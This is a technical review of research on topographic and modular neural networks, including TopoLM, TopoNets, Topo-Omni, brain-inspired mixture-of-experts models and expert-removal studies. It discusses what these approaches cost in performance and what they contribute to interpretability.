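Language models may not need a penalty on long connections to develop specialised parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary models use largely distinct sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and social reasoning, even though their training penalised neither activity nor distance. A distance penalty might do little more than gather these neurons where people can see them, as in *Growing Brains*. Researchers who can already find the scattered neurons with a program would have less reason to retrain a large model just to group them together.

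## Training neighbouring units to respond alike

Topographic training groups similar units together on purpose, whereas a distance penalty does so as a side effect of shortening connections. The researcher gives every unit in a layer a fixed position on a flat sheet and adds a term to the loss that rewards similarity between neighbours. A person can then colour the sheet by what each unit responds to and look for patches, much as neuroscientists do with brain scans. *Topoformer* describes this kind of spatial order as one way the brain is easier to interpret, at least naively, than an artificial network.

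### Rewarding similar responses

Much of this work builds on the topographic deep artificial neural network, or TDANN, a model of the visual system that Margalit, Lee and colleagues described in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (2024). *TopoLM* uses nearly the same loss in a language model. During training, the program picks small neighbourhoods of the sheet and compares every pair of units within them. For each pair it records r, the correlation between the two units' activity across a batch of inputs, and d, the inverse of the distance between them. Then

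spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, d))

Here corr(r, d) is the correlation between the two lists of numbers. As with other penalties, the program multiplies each layer's spatial loss by a weight, α, and adds it to the prediction loss. The spatial loss is 0 if similarity rises exactly in step with closeness, and 1 if similarity falls exactly in step as closeness rises.

In a row of three units, the inverse distance is 1 for each pair of neighbours and ½ for the two units at the ends. If the activity of each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.8 and that of the end pair 0.2, the spatial loss is 0. Correlations of 0.3 and 0.2 also give 0, because the loss depends only on the ordering and relative spacing of the numbers. An earlier version of the loss required the correlations to equal the inverse distances. Margalit and colleagues found that in layers with short distances between units, a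 network could meet this requirement only by making units respond almost identically.

Training neighbouring units to respond alike is a substitute for penalising the length of their connections directly. Units that respond to the same things tend to be active together, so if they sit side by side, one short bundle of fibres can serve both. A direct penalty on length is awkward in image networks like the TDANN, which reuse the same weights at every position in the image. Margalit and colleagues tested whether the substitute shortens wiring by estimating how much fibre it would take to link the active units in one layer with those in the next. A stronger spatial loss reduced the estimated length but also made the network less accurate. The fibres are hypothetical, and the network's real weights remain dense, so a person tracing its connections has as many to follow as before.

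### Rewarding similar weights

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, compare the units' incoming weights instead of their responses. On their sheet, the weights from any one input form a picture with one weight per unit. They blur each picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. The loss is

topographic loss = −(1/N) × Σ (C · C′) / (|C| |C′|)

where C is a picture, C′ is its blurred copy and N is the number of pictures. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two have the same pattern. Blurring barely changes a smooth picture, so the loss favours weights that change gradually from one unit to the next. For example, if blurring replaces three neighbouring weights with their average, the weights 1, 1 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 1 with their blurred copy, while 1, −1 and 1 have a similarity of only ⅓.

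Training neighbouring units to have similar weights can give very different results from training them to have similar responses. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, compared the two methods in small image classifiers with a single sheet of 121 units, rewarding similarity only between immediate neighbours. Only the networks trained for similar weights developed smooth maps. Those trained for similar responses lowered their loss by making some pairs of units almost perfectly correlated while the rest stayed largely unrelated. The maps looked very different when Truong and Hasson used a loss that also depends on distance, as TopoLM's does.

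Units trained to have similar weights were also inactive on far fewer inputs than those in ordinary networks. Truong and Hasson consider this an advantage because the units are more sensitive to differences between images. It is probably a disadvantage for someone trying to label units, since a unit that is active on more inputs is usually harder to describe. Topography and activation sparsity may therefore conflict, at least with this kind of loss.

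### Building locality into attention

Topoformer has no spatial loss. Its designers changed the attention layer so that signals mix only locally:

attention = softmax(QMKᵀ / √dₖ) V W_local

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of channels in each key. In ordinary attention, each key channel is multiplied by the matching query channel. Here M, a matrix of zeros and ones, connects each key channel to a small circle of query channels around the same position on the sheet. W_local is an output matrix that gives each channel input only from nearby channels. Neighbouring channels share much of their input, so they come to respond alike.

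### How much performance the maps cost

| Model | Measure | Ordinary version | Topographic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP, a test of grammar | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE, a set of language tasks | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Topoformer | GLUE | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| TDANN | Object recognition | 48.5% | 43.9% |

The *TopoLM* comparison is clean because the two models differ only in whether α is 2.5 or zero. The gap in pretraining loss means that the topographic model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability. *TopoLM* describes the drop in performance as virtually nil, which fits the GLUE result better than the other two results. It suggests that the spatial loss, which stayed on during fine-tuning for the GLUE tasks, helped there by preventing overfitting.

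Topoformer and its control each had a single attention head. A version with several heads scored 78.1, so some of the drop in score comes from using only one head. In a one-layer model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the circles of queries lowered accuracy from 83% to 81%, and adding the local output table lowered it to 75%.

For vision, Deb and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They applied their loss at eight places in the image network ResNet-18, similar to those where the TDANN has its spatial loss, and measured how far each method's accuracy fell from its own ordinary baseline. Accuracy fell by 3% for the TopoNet and 6% for the TDANN. The two methods are not fully matched, because the TopoNet learned from labels and the TDANN did not. The TDANN figure is also uncertain, since Margalit and colleagues' own results show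 a fall of 4.6 percentage points, or about 9% of the original accuracy.

With the strongest topography, a TopoNet's accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 41% for LLCNN-G, an older method that blends the signals of neighbouring units. Weaker topography also reduced accuracy noticeably. A TopoNet based on ResNet-50 was only about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, a much shallower network.

Deb and colleagues also trained language models of about 125 million parameters with two designs. On BLiMP, the topographic models did about as well as the ordinary one when trained on Wikipedia, and came close to it when trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. TopoLM, trained on a sample of the same size from the same collection, lost five points on BLiMP. The TopoNets method may therefore reduce performance less on language as well, but a proper comparison would need maps of equal smoothness.

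### Fewer dimensions and more near-copies

When neighbours respond alike, a layer's activity varies in fewer independent ways. Researchers measure this with

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Four unrelated units with a variance of 1 each give 4²/4 = 4. If the four are exact copies, all the variance lies in one direction, and the result is 4²/4² = 1. In a late layer of the TDANN, the spatial loss reduced the figure from 27.8 to 13.2. The corresponding region of the human brain scored 16.7.

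Across Deb and colleagues' vision and language models, dimensionality fell as the maps became smoother, but it had no significant correlation with performance. The topography is therefore a more likely cause of the drop than less accurate networks having learned less.

Near-copies also make a network easier to shrink. When Deb and colleagues deleted the smallest weights, TopoNets lost less performance than ordinary networks. They also shrank the sheets in a language model, which cut the weights in those layers by 80% and the whole model from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters. The most topographic models largely kept their performance.

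It is unclear whether training neighbouring units to respond alike makes a network easier to interpret. There are fewer distinct units to describe, but if the network still represents the same number of features, it has to fit them into fewer independent directions, which could increase superposition. Deb and colleagues conclude that topography makes models more interpretable, but their experiments measured performance, efficiency and resemblance to the brain, not how many meanings each unit has.

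### What appears on the maps

To find a patch, researchers show a network two kinds of input and test whether each unit responds differently to them. *TopoLM* used 160 sentences and 160 strings of made-up words, the same material that neuroscientists use to locate a person's language network. Several patches in the model responded more strongly to sentences, and others responded more strongly to verbs or to nouns.

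They measured clustering with Moran's I, which is 1 when neighbours are perfectly alike and about 0 when the arrangement is random. For the difference between verbs and nouns, TopoLM scored 0.48, the ordinary model 0.11 and human brain scans 0.96. The team then blurred the models' activity to imitate a scanner, which records many neurons at once. This raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the ordinary model's to 0.60. Published maps often include this blurring, so some of the clustering they show can come from the blurring rather than the network.

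In TopoLM, the verb and noun patches were clear for concrete words and faint for abstract ones, as in an earlier brain study. But people's language networks respond more to sentences than to the same words in scrambled order, a difference that neither TopoLM's patches nor the ordinary model showed.

*Topoformer* tested its model on eight sets of sentences. The maps clearly separated living from non-living things, concrete from abstract meanings, and visual from movement-related ones, but they separated grammatical differences only weakly. *TopoLM* tested the Topoformer model on verbs and nouns and found a smooth map in which few or no units had a statistically reliable preference for either. A map can therefore look orderly without reflecting the distinction a researcher has in mind.

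In vision, the TDANN developed patches for faces, bodies and places, similar in number and size to those in the human brain. It also developed patches for objects, which the corresponding brain region lacks. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports that TDANNs reproduce the brain's division between animate and inanimate things but not its arrangement of objects by how people act on them.

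Some patches are hard to label. Deb and colleagues mapped how far back in the text each unit of a language model is affected by earlier words. One group of clusters was affected only by recent words and another by words much further back, but a third fitted neither description. The map shows that the units in this third group belong together, but not what they do.

A person who only wants a map may not need to train a topographic network. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* (2023) took the features of an ordinary trained image network and arranged them on a sheet afterwards. This doesn't change the network's computation, so its accuracy stays the same. The resulting map also had regions for faces and scenes. Some constraint on the arrangement still seems necessary. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, networks trained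 on natural images formed smooth maps only when training rewarded neighbouring units for having similar weights.

### One sheet for sight, sound and language

The largest of these models is Topo-Omni, which has about 3 billion parameters. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, built it from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text. Topo-Omni has a single sheet, rather than a separate one for each layer as in earlier models. The vision and audio layers sit side by side on it, with the language layers above them.

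After each layer, Topo-Omni multiplies the activity by an adjustable matrix W to map it onto the sheet, then by the inverse of W to map it back. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained Topo-Omni on 4,364 videos, using the original model's captions as the target outputs. On OmniBench, which tests understanding of images, sound and text together, Topo-Omni scored 43.8% and a matching model trained without the spatial loss scored 43.7%.

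The lack of a measurable loss in performance is encouraging, but the design makes it less surprising. As long as W has an exact inverse, the two multiplications cancel out, so the map can change without affecting the output. Training on the original model's captions also kept Topo-Omni close to its starting point. The result shows that researchers can add a map to a capable model without measurably reducing its performance, which is different from training a model under the constraint from the start, as was done with TopoLM.

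AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested whether the patch for faces affects the model's answers. They calculated the difference between the units' average response to faces and their average response to everything else. Adding this difference to 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every input. Subtracting it from the most selective 10% of units in the vision layers reduced face recognition almost to zero but left recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Subtracting the corresponding differences in the patches for those other categories had little effect on face recognition.

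This is good evidence that the face-selective units contribute to face recognition. The test differs from ablation because subtracting the difference pushes units away from their response to faces rather than just switching them off. Part of the selectivity may therefore come from the direction of the push. AlKhamissi and colleagues also got much weaker results when they tried to induce the other patches' categories.

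The twin model without a spatial loss had about as many selective units, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered across the sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the same tests can find such units in ordinary models, where researchers can also suppress them. The spatial loss grouped the units together without making them more selective, much as the distance penalty did in *Growing Brains*.

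They also used Topo-Omni to look for brain areas that nobody had described. In scans of 83 people watching videos, they found areas in the frontal part of the brain that they associate with animals and natural landscapes. But the landscape clips all came from one video of mountain biking, and the animal clips from one called "planetearth", so the areas might be responding to something else in those videos, such as the camera movement or the soundtrack. Anyone who names a patch after the inputs that activate it could mislabel it in the same way.

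### Knowing where without knowing how

Suppose an engineer wants to know how a language model recognises verbs. A map like TopoLM's can show which units respond more to verbs than to nouns, but not which earlier signals those units combine or how later layers use the result. The string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model shows both for its own task. The connections in a topographic model are still dense, so after finding the verb patch, the engineer would still have to trace many connections into and out of it.

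Each unit in a patch may also have several meanings. In Topo-Omni's face patch, the average responses to faces and to other categories differed by only 0.36 standard deviations, so the two sets of responses overlapped heavily. *Topoformer* found that contrasting sentences, such as animate and inanimate ones, produced very similar overall activity, with small differences. It found the same overlap in ordinary models and described polysemantic units as an unsolved problem. A spatial loss doesn't discourage such units, because two neighbours can respond alike by having the same mixture of meanings.

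None of these teams tested whether people understand a topographic network better than its non-topographic counterpart. They measured how smooth the maps were and how closely they resembled the brain's. The most relevant evidence comes from the Topoformer team, who scanned five people reading 1,000 short sentences. They looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the model and in each person's language network, then checked them on sentences not used in the search. The two strongest patterns matched well and formed smooth maps.

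The Topoformer team could not easily interpret the main dimensions of the model's map or the brain's. An ordinary transformer also matched the brain scans, so the match did not depend on topography. Topoformer added a way to draw the model's side of the match on a flat sheet.

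## Networks trained or built to divide into modules

A topographic map can show where a network's face units are, but those units are still connected to everything around them. To study one part of a network by itself, a person needs a module, meaning a part that exchanges little information with the rest. Penalties on long connections sometimes produce modules as a by-product. Researchers have also tried to produce them directly, either by penalising connections between groups of neurons or by building a network from separate parts that handle different inputs.

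### Penalising connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, assign the neurons on both sides of a layer to k clusters. They define clusterability as the share of squared weight that stays within clusters:

C = (sum of w² over connections within clusters) / (sum of w² over all connections)

For example, if two connections within clusters have weights of 2 and two connections between clusters have weights of 1, C is 8/10, or 0.8. Squaring the weights makes the strongest connections count most. Choosing k equal clusters at random would give a C of about 1/k, which is 0.5 for two clusters and 0.25 for four.

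Ordinary networks score close to chance. Golechha and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm to look for groups of strongly connected neurons in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With two clusters, C was only 0.6, so anyone who studied one cluster in isolation would ignore connections that hold 40% of the squared weight.

Earlier work was slightly more encouraging. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues measured clustering with the n-cut, which adds up the fraction of each cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. They compared trained networks with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six well-known image classifiers were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

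The task also affected how clustered the networks became. In one experiment, each image contained two digits side by side. Some networks had to add two different digits and give the last digit of the sum, so they could process each half of the image separately before combining the results. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more clustered than networks that saw the same digit twice and only had to name it. Training therefore does make the weights more modular, but not nearly enough for a person to treat the clusters as separate.

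Filan and colleagues also trained networks to be more clustered, with little loss of accuracy. Their penalty required expensive calculations on a matrix that describes the whole network, so they tested it only on a small network and digits of 7 × 7 pixels. Golechha and colleagues use something much cheaper:

total loss = prediction loss − λ × C

Here C is a reward, so training raises it. The researchers assign neurons to clusters at the start, using consecutive blocks of equal size. Clusters found by an algorithm gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during training. This fits the symmetry argument, since training can build a module out of any neurons in a layer.

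The reward works very well on its own terms. Pythia-70m, a small language model, went from near chance to almost complete separation after two passes of fine-tuning:

| Number of clusters | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

A small transformer also learned modular addition perfectly with every part of it fully divided into clusters.

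Golechha and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such networks to be simpler. A standard result in geometry guarantees that a layer of n neurons has room for about e^(ε²n/8) directions that barely overlap, where ε is the overlap allowed. With ε at 0.5, that is roughly 37 trillion directions for a layer of 1,000 neurons, but only about 2,500 for a cluster of 250. Splitting the layer into four separate clusters would therefore leave about 10,000 directions in all, far fewer for a researcher to search for features. But the calculation only counts the available directions. As with topographic training, fitting the same features into fewer directions could increase superposition.

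### Separate wiring without separate jobs

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Golechha and colleagues said that the clusters specialised. They used ablation to test whether each cluster was sufficient or necessary for a task. In a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another for deer. The cluster that mainly recognised ships also helped recognise aeroplanes and birds, and they suggested that it detected pointed front ends.

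They ran similar tests on GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. In the ordinary version, about 30% of the samples that the full model got right needed more than one cluster. In the modular version, only about 1% did. However, an appendix describes many samples for which three of the four clusters could each produce the right answer alone. The clusters were redundant on those samples, so the 1% figure is not good evidence that they specialised.

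A revision in July 2025 dropped the claim. Models trained to be modular showed no more specialisation than ordinary ones. This held for image classifiers, GPT-2, Pythia and Google's Gemma, which the researchers tested on chemistry questions. Some clusters in the CIFAR-10 network were necessary for particular categories, but that alone doesn't show that training for modularity made them so.

The revision kept the finding that modular networks have smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that were unnecessary for recognising a given category, then counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had 61% more parameters on average than those in modular networks. Part of this difference follows directly from how the modular networks are trained. With four equal clusters, three-quarters of the possible connections in a layer run between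 clusters, and training has already pushed those towards zero. The search therefore has less to remove, much as the circuit search in a weight-sparse model starts with fewer edges.

Separate wiring might fail to produce separate functions partly because the reward depends only on weights, so four clusters that all learned the same thing would receive as much reward as four specialized ones. In the language models, the researchers divided only the feedforward layers, so the attention layers could still mix information from different clusters. The modular transformer that learned addition appears to use the same algorithm as an ordinary one. Clune and colleagues had already seen modules form on a task with no separate parts, and the revised result shows that the same caution applies to language models.

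### Experts modelled on brain networks

A researcher who wants modules with distinct jobs can assign the jobs. One 2024 method that Golechha and colleagues mention, gradient routing, fixes in advance which tasks each part of the network learns, so that a user can later delete an unwanted ability. The most explicitly brain-like example comes from some of the researchers behind Topo-Omni. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided language models into four experts, each based on a network in the human brain:

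- The language expert corresponds to regions that respond to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or music.
- The logic expert corresponds to the multiple demand network, which becomes more active as problems get harder.
- The social expert corresponds to the theory of mind network, which people use to reason about what others believe and intend.
- The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active during memory and imagination and helps people follow long stories.

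They started with a finished language model and made four copies of every layer. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one of the copies. A token can therefore go to the language expert in one layer and the logic expert in the next. Training had three stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning and had GPT-4o assign each sentence to one of the four experts. Each expert then trained on the tokens assigned to it.
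2. They froze the experts and trained only the routers, on the same examples.
3. They trained everything together on 939,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, with nothing to keep the experts apart.

The division remained almost unchanged through the last stage, even though that stage used about 300 times as many examples as the first, so the small amount of training in the first stage was apparently enough to establish it.

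AlKhamissi and colleagues then checked what the routers had learned. Questions about social situations mostly went to the social expert and arithmetic to the logic expert. This test was not fully independent of the training data, because the model that wrote the questions received the same descriptions of the brain networks that GPT-4o had used to label that data. A better test used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for an unrelated study. The more a sentence was about someone's mental state, the more likely the router was to choose the social expert, with a correlation of 0.7. In all five models they trained, early layers relied mainly on the language expert and later layers on the others, although the researchers had not specified this pattern.

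Removing experts showed that they affect the model's answers. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on two mathematics tests. Removing the social expert slightly raised them, so that expert may have been interfering. Removing the language expert hurt performance on nearly everything. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some subtasks depended on several experts.

The researchers also borrowed the tests that neuroscientists use to locate these networks in a person's brain. The test for the multiple demand network picked out the logic expert. The language test picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The theory of mind test was much less successful at finding the social expert, possibly because it had only ten pairs of examples, compared with 240 for language.

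### What the division costs and explains

AlKhamissi and colleagues say their model matches or outperforms comparable ones. They compared it with an ordinary dense model and with a model whose four experts per layer had no assigned roles. All three were trained on matching data.

| Base model | Version | GSM8K (school maths) | Minerva (harder maths) | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
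| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| | Experts without assigned jobs | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| | Brain-like experts | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| | Experts without assigned jobs | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| | Brain-like experts | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent*

Splitting the model into experts lowered every score. Giving the experts brain-like jobs recovered, on average across the four tests, about 90% of the loss in the smaller model and a little under half in the larger one. The dense 3-billion-parameter model still had the highest score on all four, and its 3.2-point lead on MMLU is several times the margin of error. "Matches or outperforms" is therefore a fair description of the comparison with other expert models, but too generous for the one with the larger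 dense model. The paper also reports better scores after removing one expert, but some of these are the best of several removals the researchers tried.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their training method only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones needed a change in design. In most large models with experts, only the feedforward layers are separate, and all the experts share the attention layers. With that design, the experts specialised in the 1-billion-parameter Llama but not in either model above 1.5 billion parameters. When each expert had its own attention layer, the experts specialised in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

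The specialized experts make the model easier to interpret, but only coarsely. The router gives a label for every token in every layer, and switching an expert off has fairly predictable effects. With only the language and logic experts active, for example, the model answered an emotional message coherently but without much empathy. But each expert is still a full copy of a dense layer, so the label "logic", like a patch on a topographic map, shows where the arithmetic happens but not how. The researchers also chose the four categories, and a model may contain important mechanisms that don't fit any of them.

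AlKhamissi and colleagues left open whether the experts work like the brain networks they imitate, because they lacked suitable brain recordings. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) addresses this question using whole models, each fine-tuned on a single cognitive domain. Each expert improved at predicting text from its own domain by 10 to 22 percentage points more than the other experts did, depending on the base model.

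MONET, a 2024 design, uses many narrow experts instead of a few broad ones, with the aim of making each one monosemantic. Its designers don't choose what each expert specialises in. According to Golechha and colleagues, the model learns during training to send different types of input to different experts. This avoids forcing human categories on the model, but someone then has to work out what each expert does and check that the description is right.

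### Specialisation that nobody asked for

Researchers may not need to assign jobs to parts of a network if it divides up the work on its own. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained image networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks separated into two subnetworks, one for each task, without being instructed to.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* provides the most thorough evidence from language models. The team tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item came in two versions that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "86 + 15" might become "86 + 16". For every feedforward neuron, they calculated

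attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's activity would push the model towards the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two versions and the answer depends on that difference. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared the lists.

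Lists from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average and lists from different domains by 3.0%. A clustering algorithm run without the domain labels largely recovered the four domains from the overlaps. When the team replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the alternative version, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

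| Domain the neurons came from | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so neurons for social reasoning might only be detecting words about people. To test this, the team ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. They found a split between language and everything else, but no finer divisions among kinds of reasoning. This makes vocabulary a less likely explanation, though GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models. Further tests that controlled for similar wording led to the same conclusion.

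These neurons have different jobs, but they may not form modules, meaning groups of neurons that interact mostly with each other. The study measured which neurons matter for each task but not how strongly they connect. Even within a domain, an overlap of 12.9% means most of the top neurons for one task were not top neurons for another. The structure that emerges without instruction is best described as a functional division of labour among scattered neurons.

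The result also bears on why brains have specialised regions. These models specialise without any penalty on activity, so an energy limit can't be necessary for specialisation. The researchers suggest that separating computations keeps them from interfering with each other during both learning and use. Rueckl's what-and-where networks divided into modules for much the same reason.

### How routing works in large models

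Companies already train very large models with separate experts, though they do it to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feedforward layer is replaced by many smaller networks and a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, keeps the few highest, and turns their scores into shares that add up to 1. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is its share, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Training adjusts the router along with everything else. The model can store a great deal in its experts while each token uses only a small part of it.

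*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares this design to a brain whose specialised regions work together. Routing alone doesn't guarantee that experts will specialise or that their choices will make sense to a person, though the comparison suggests both.

In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) taught small recurrent networks 82 short cognitive tasks. Each layer had an expert with 32 neurons, one with 16, and a shortcut that does no computation. Across 20 training runs of the basic design, the amount of computation the routers allocated to each task was essentially unrelated between runs (average correlation 0.03).

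The router's shares were also a poor guide to which experts mattered. When Cook and colleagues blocked every expert whose share was below 2.5%, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 16.4%, so a person who ignored those experts because of their small shares would have badly misunderstood the model.

Penalizing the use of large experts, an idea inspired by the brain's energy budget, raised the correlation between runs to 0.15. The penalty for each expert was its share of use multiplied by the square of its size, so full use of the 32-neuron expert carried a penalty of 1,024, the 16-neuron expert 256, and the shortcut zero. The correlation rose to 0.71 when the researchers also reduced the penalty on tasks that the model was still getting wrong, which let it use large experts until it had learned the task.

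The low-share experts still mattered, so the researchers began switching them off at random during training. Blocking them after training then reduced accuracy only from about 86% to the mid-70s. Cook and colleagues call the effect of this change on performance relatively minor, but it lowered accuracy with nothing blocked from 98% to about 86%. These models are tiny, and their experts differ in size, unlike those in most language models. Still, they show that readable pathways may need constraints beyond routing.

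### Removing families of experts from Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) looked for modules in a much larger model, Cohere's Command A+. It has 218 billion parameters and uses about 25 billion of them for each token. Each token goes through 8 of 128 experts, plus one that is always on.

The researchers first recorded which experts the router chose for different kinds of text. They then picked the 16 experts most associated with each of six subjects: mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They preregistered these six families, fixing them in writing before removing anything. To remove a family, they prevented the router from choosing the experts in it, so tokens went to the next-best experts.

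Salomone and colleagues measured damage as the rise in the model's loss on each kind of text. They counted a family as a module if removing it did clearly more damage to its own subject than removing 16 random experts did, and if the damage to every related subject was at most a third of the damage to its own.

| Family | Damage to own subject | Threshold from random removals | Worst damage to a related subject | Ratio |
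|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

By these figures, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass, though Spanish by only 0.002. When the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty, only Arabic still passed. Removing the Arabic experts made the model about six times as uncertain about each token of Arabic. Arabic also passed on a second collection of text, and again when they repeated the work on a more precise version of the model.

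The other results depended on how selectivity was measured. The Spanish family was clearly selective on one collection of text and borderline on another. Removing the mathematics family raised the loss mostly on mathematics, but when the model had to solve problems, it also did worse on general reasoning. Removing the code family raised the loss on code but didn't change how many programming problems the model solved.

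Those problem-solving tests were very small. The mathematics test had 25 problems, so the reported drop of 16 percentage points is four problems. The code test had 60 problems and the general one 80, and the researchers ran each test once. They estimated the effect of random removals from only about ten draws. The main result depends on the loss measurements, which used 80 to 150 passages per subject and are more reliable.

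To check that their method could find modules, Salomone and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets of experts for different languages overlapped by 0.60, while those for languages and tasks overlapped by 0.19. The corresponding figures for Command A+ were 0.49 and 0.40, so its routing separates subjects much less. This is a useful check on the routing analysis but less so on the removal test, because the reported figures describe only which experts Qwen3 uses. They also did not test the method on a model known to have no modules.

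Another reason for caution is that the researchers, who blocked experts in every layer, appear to identify each one by a single number throughout the model. They report, for instance, that the Spanish and Arabic families share experts 30 and 86. But experts within a layer are interchangeable, as neurons are, so their numbering is arbitrary, and expert 30 in one layer has no built-in relation to expert 30 in the next. If the researchers grouped experts into families by number, they could easily have missed a module made of differently numbered experts in different layers.

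Redundancy could also hide modules, because the next-best experts may partly take over when others are removed. Removing up to 32 of the experts used most across all subjects lowered the score on general questions by only about 11 percentage points. As in Cook and colleagues' small networks, how much the router used an expert poorly predicted how much the model's performance depended on it.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates cleanly because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share machinery. But Chinese also has its own script, and its family failed by a wide margin. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain why Arabic is special.

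This result may be compatible with the finding that language models keep their cognitive domains apart. The two studies examined different models and different units, and the neurons for physical reasoning could be both well separated from the rest and scattered over dozens of experts. The studies also used different standards. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports average damage to other domains, which was at most about a quarter of the damage within a domain. All four domains would pass the one-third rule if it were applied to averages, but Salomone and colleagues applied it to the worst case.

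### Narrow experts and mixed experts

Another possibility is that experts specialise in tasks much narrower than "mathematics" or "Spanish", as Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They tested twelve models with k-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the activity of only k neurons. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using many, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that concept, whereas a concept that takes many neurons to detect is spread across them.

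Neurons inside experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in the feedforward layers of dense models, and a single neuron often came close to the best score. The difference grew as models used a smaller share of their experts on each token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also found that sparser networks had more monosemantic features. A plausible reason is that a neuron inside an expert handles only the tokens that the router sends there, so it has fewer features to represent, and features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other.

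This is encouraging because it suggests that some very large models are already a little easier to interpret than dense ones, as a side effect of saving computation. But the twelve models compared also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of routing. A probe also tests only for concepts the researcher has thought of, and a neuron that detects one of them well may respond to other things nobody checked.

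An expert can be hard to interpret even when its individual neurons are easy to interpret. *RouterInterp*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proposes that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow features, a pattern it calls superposed specialisation. For example, one expert might deal with closing brackets, French place names and drug doses. The method finds the features that best predict when the router chooses an expert and combines them into one description. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions had 57% higher detection accuracy.

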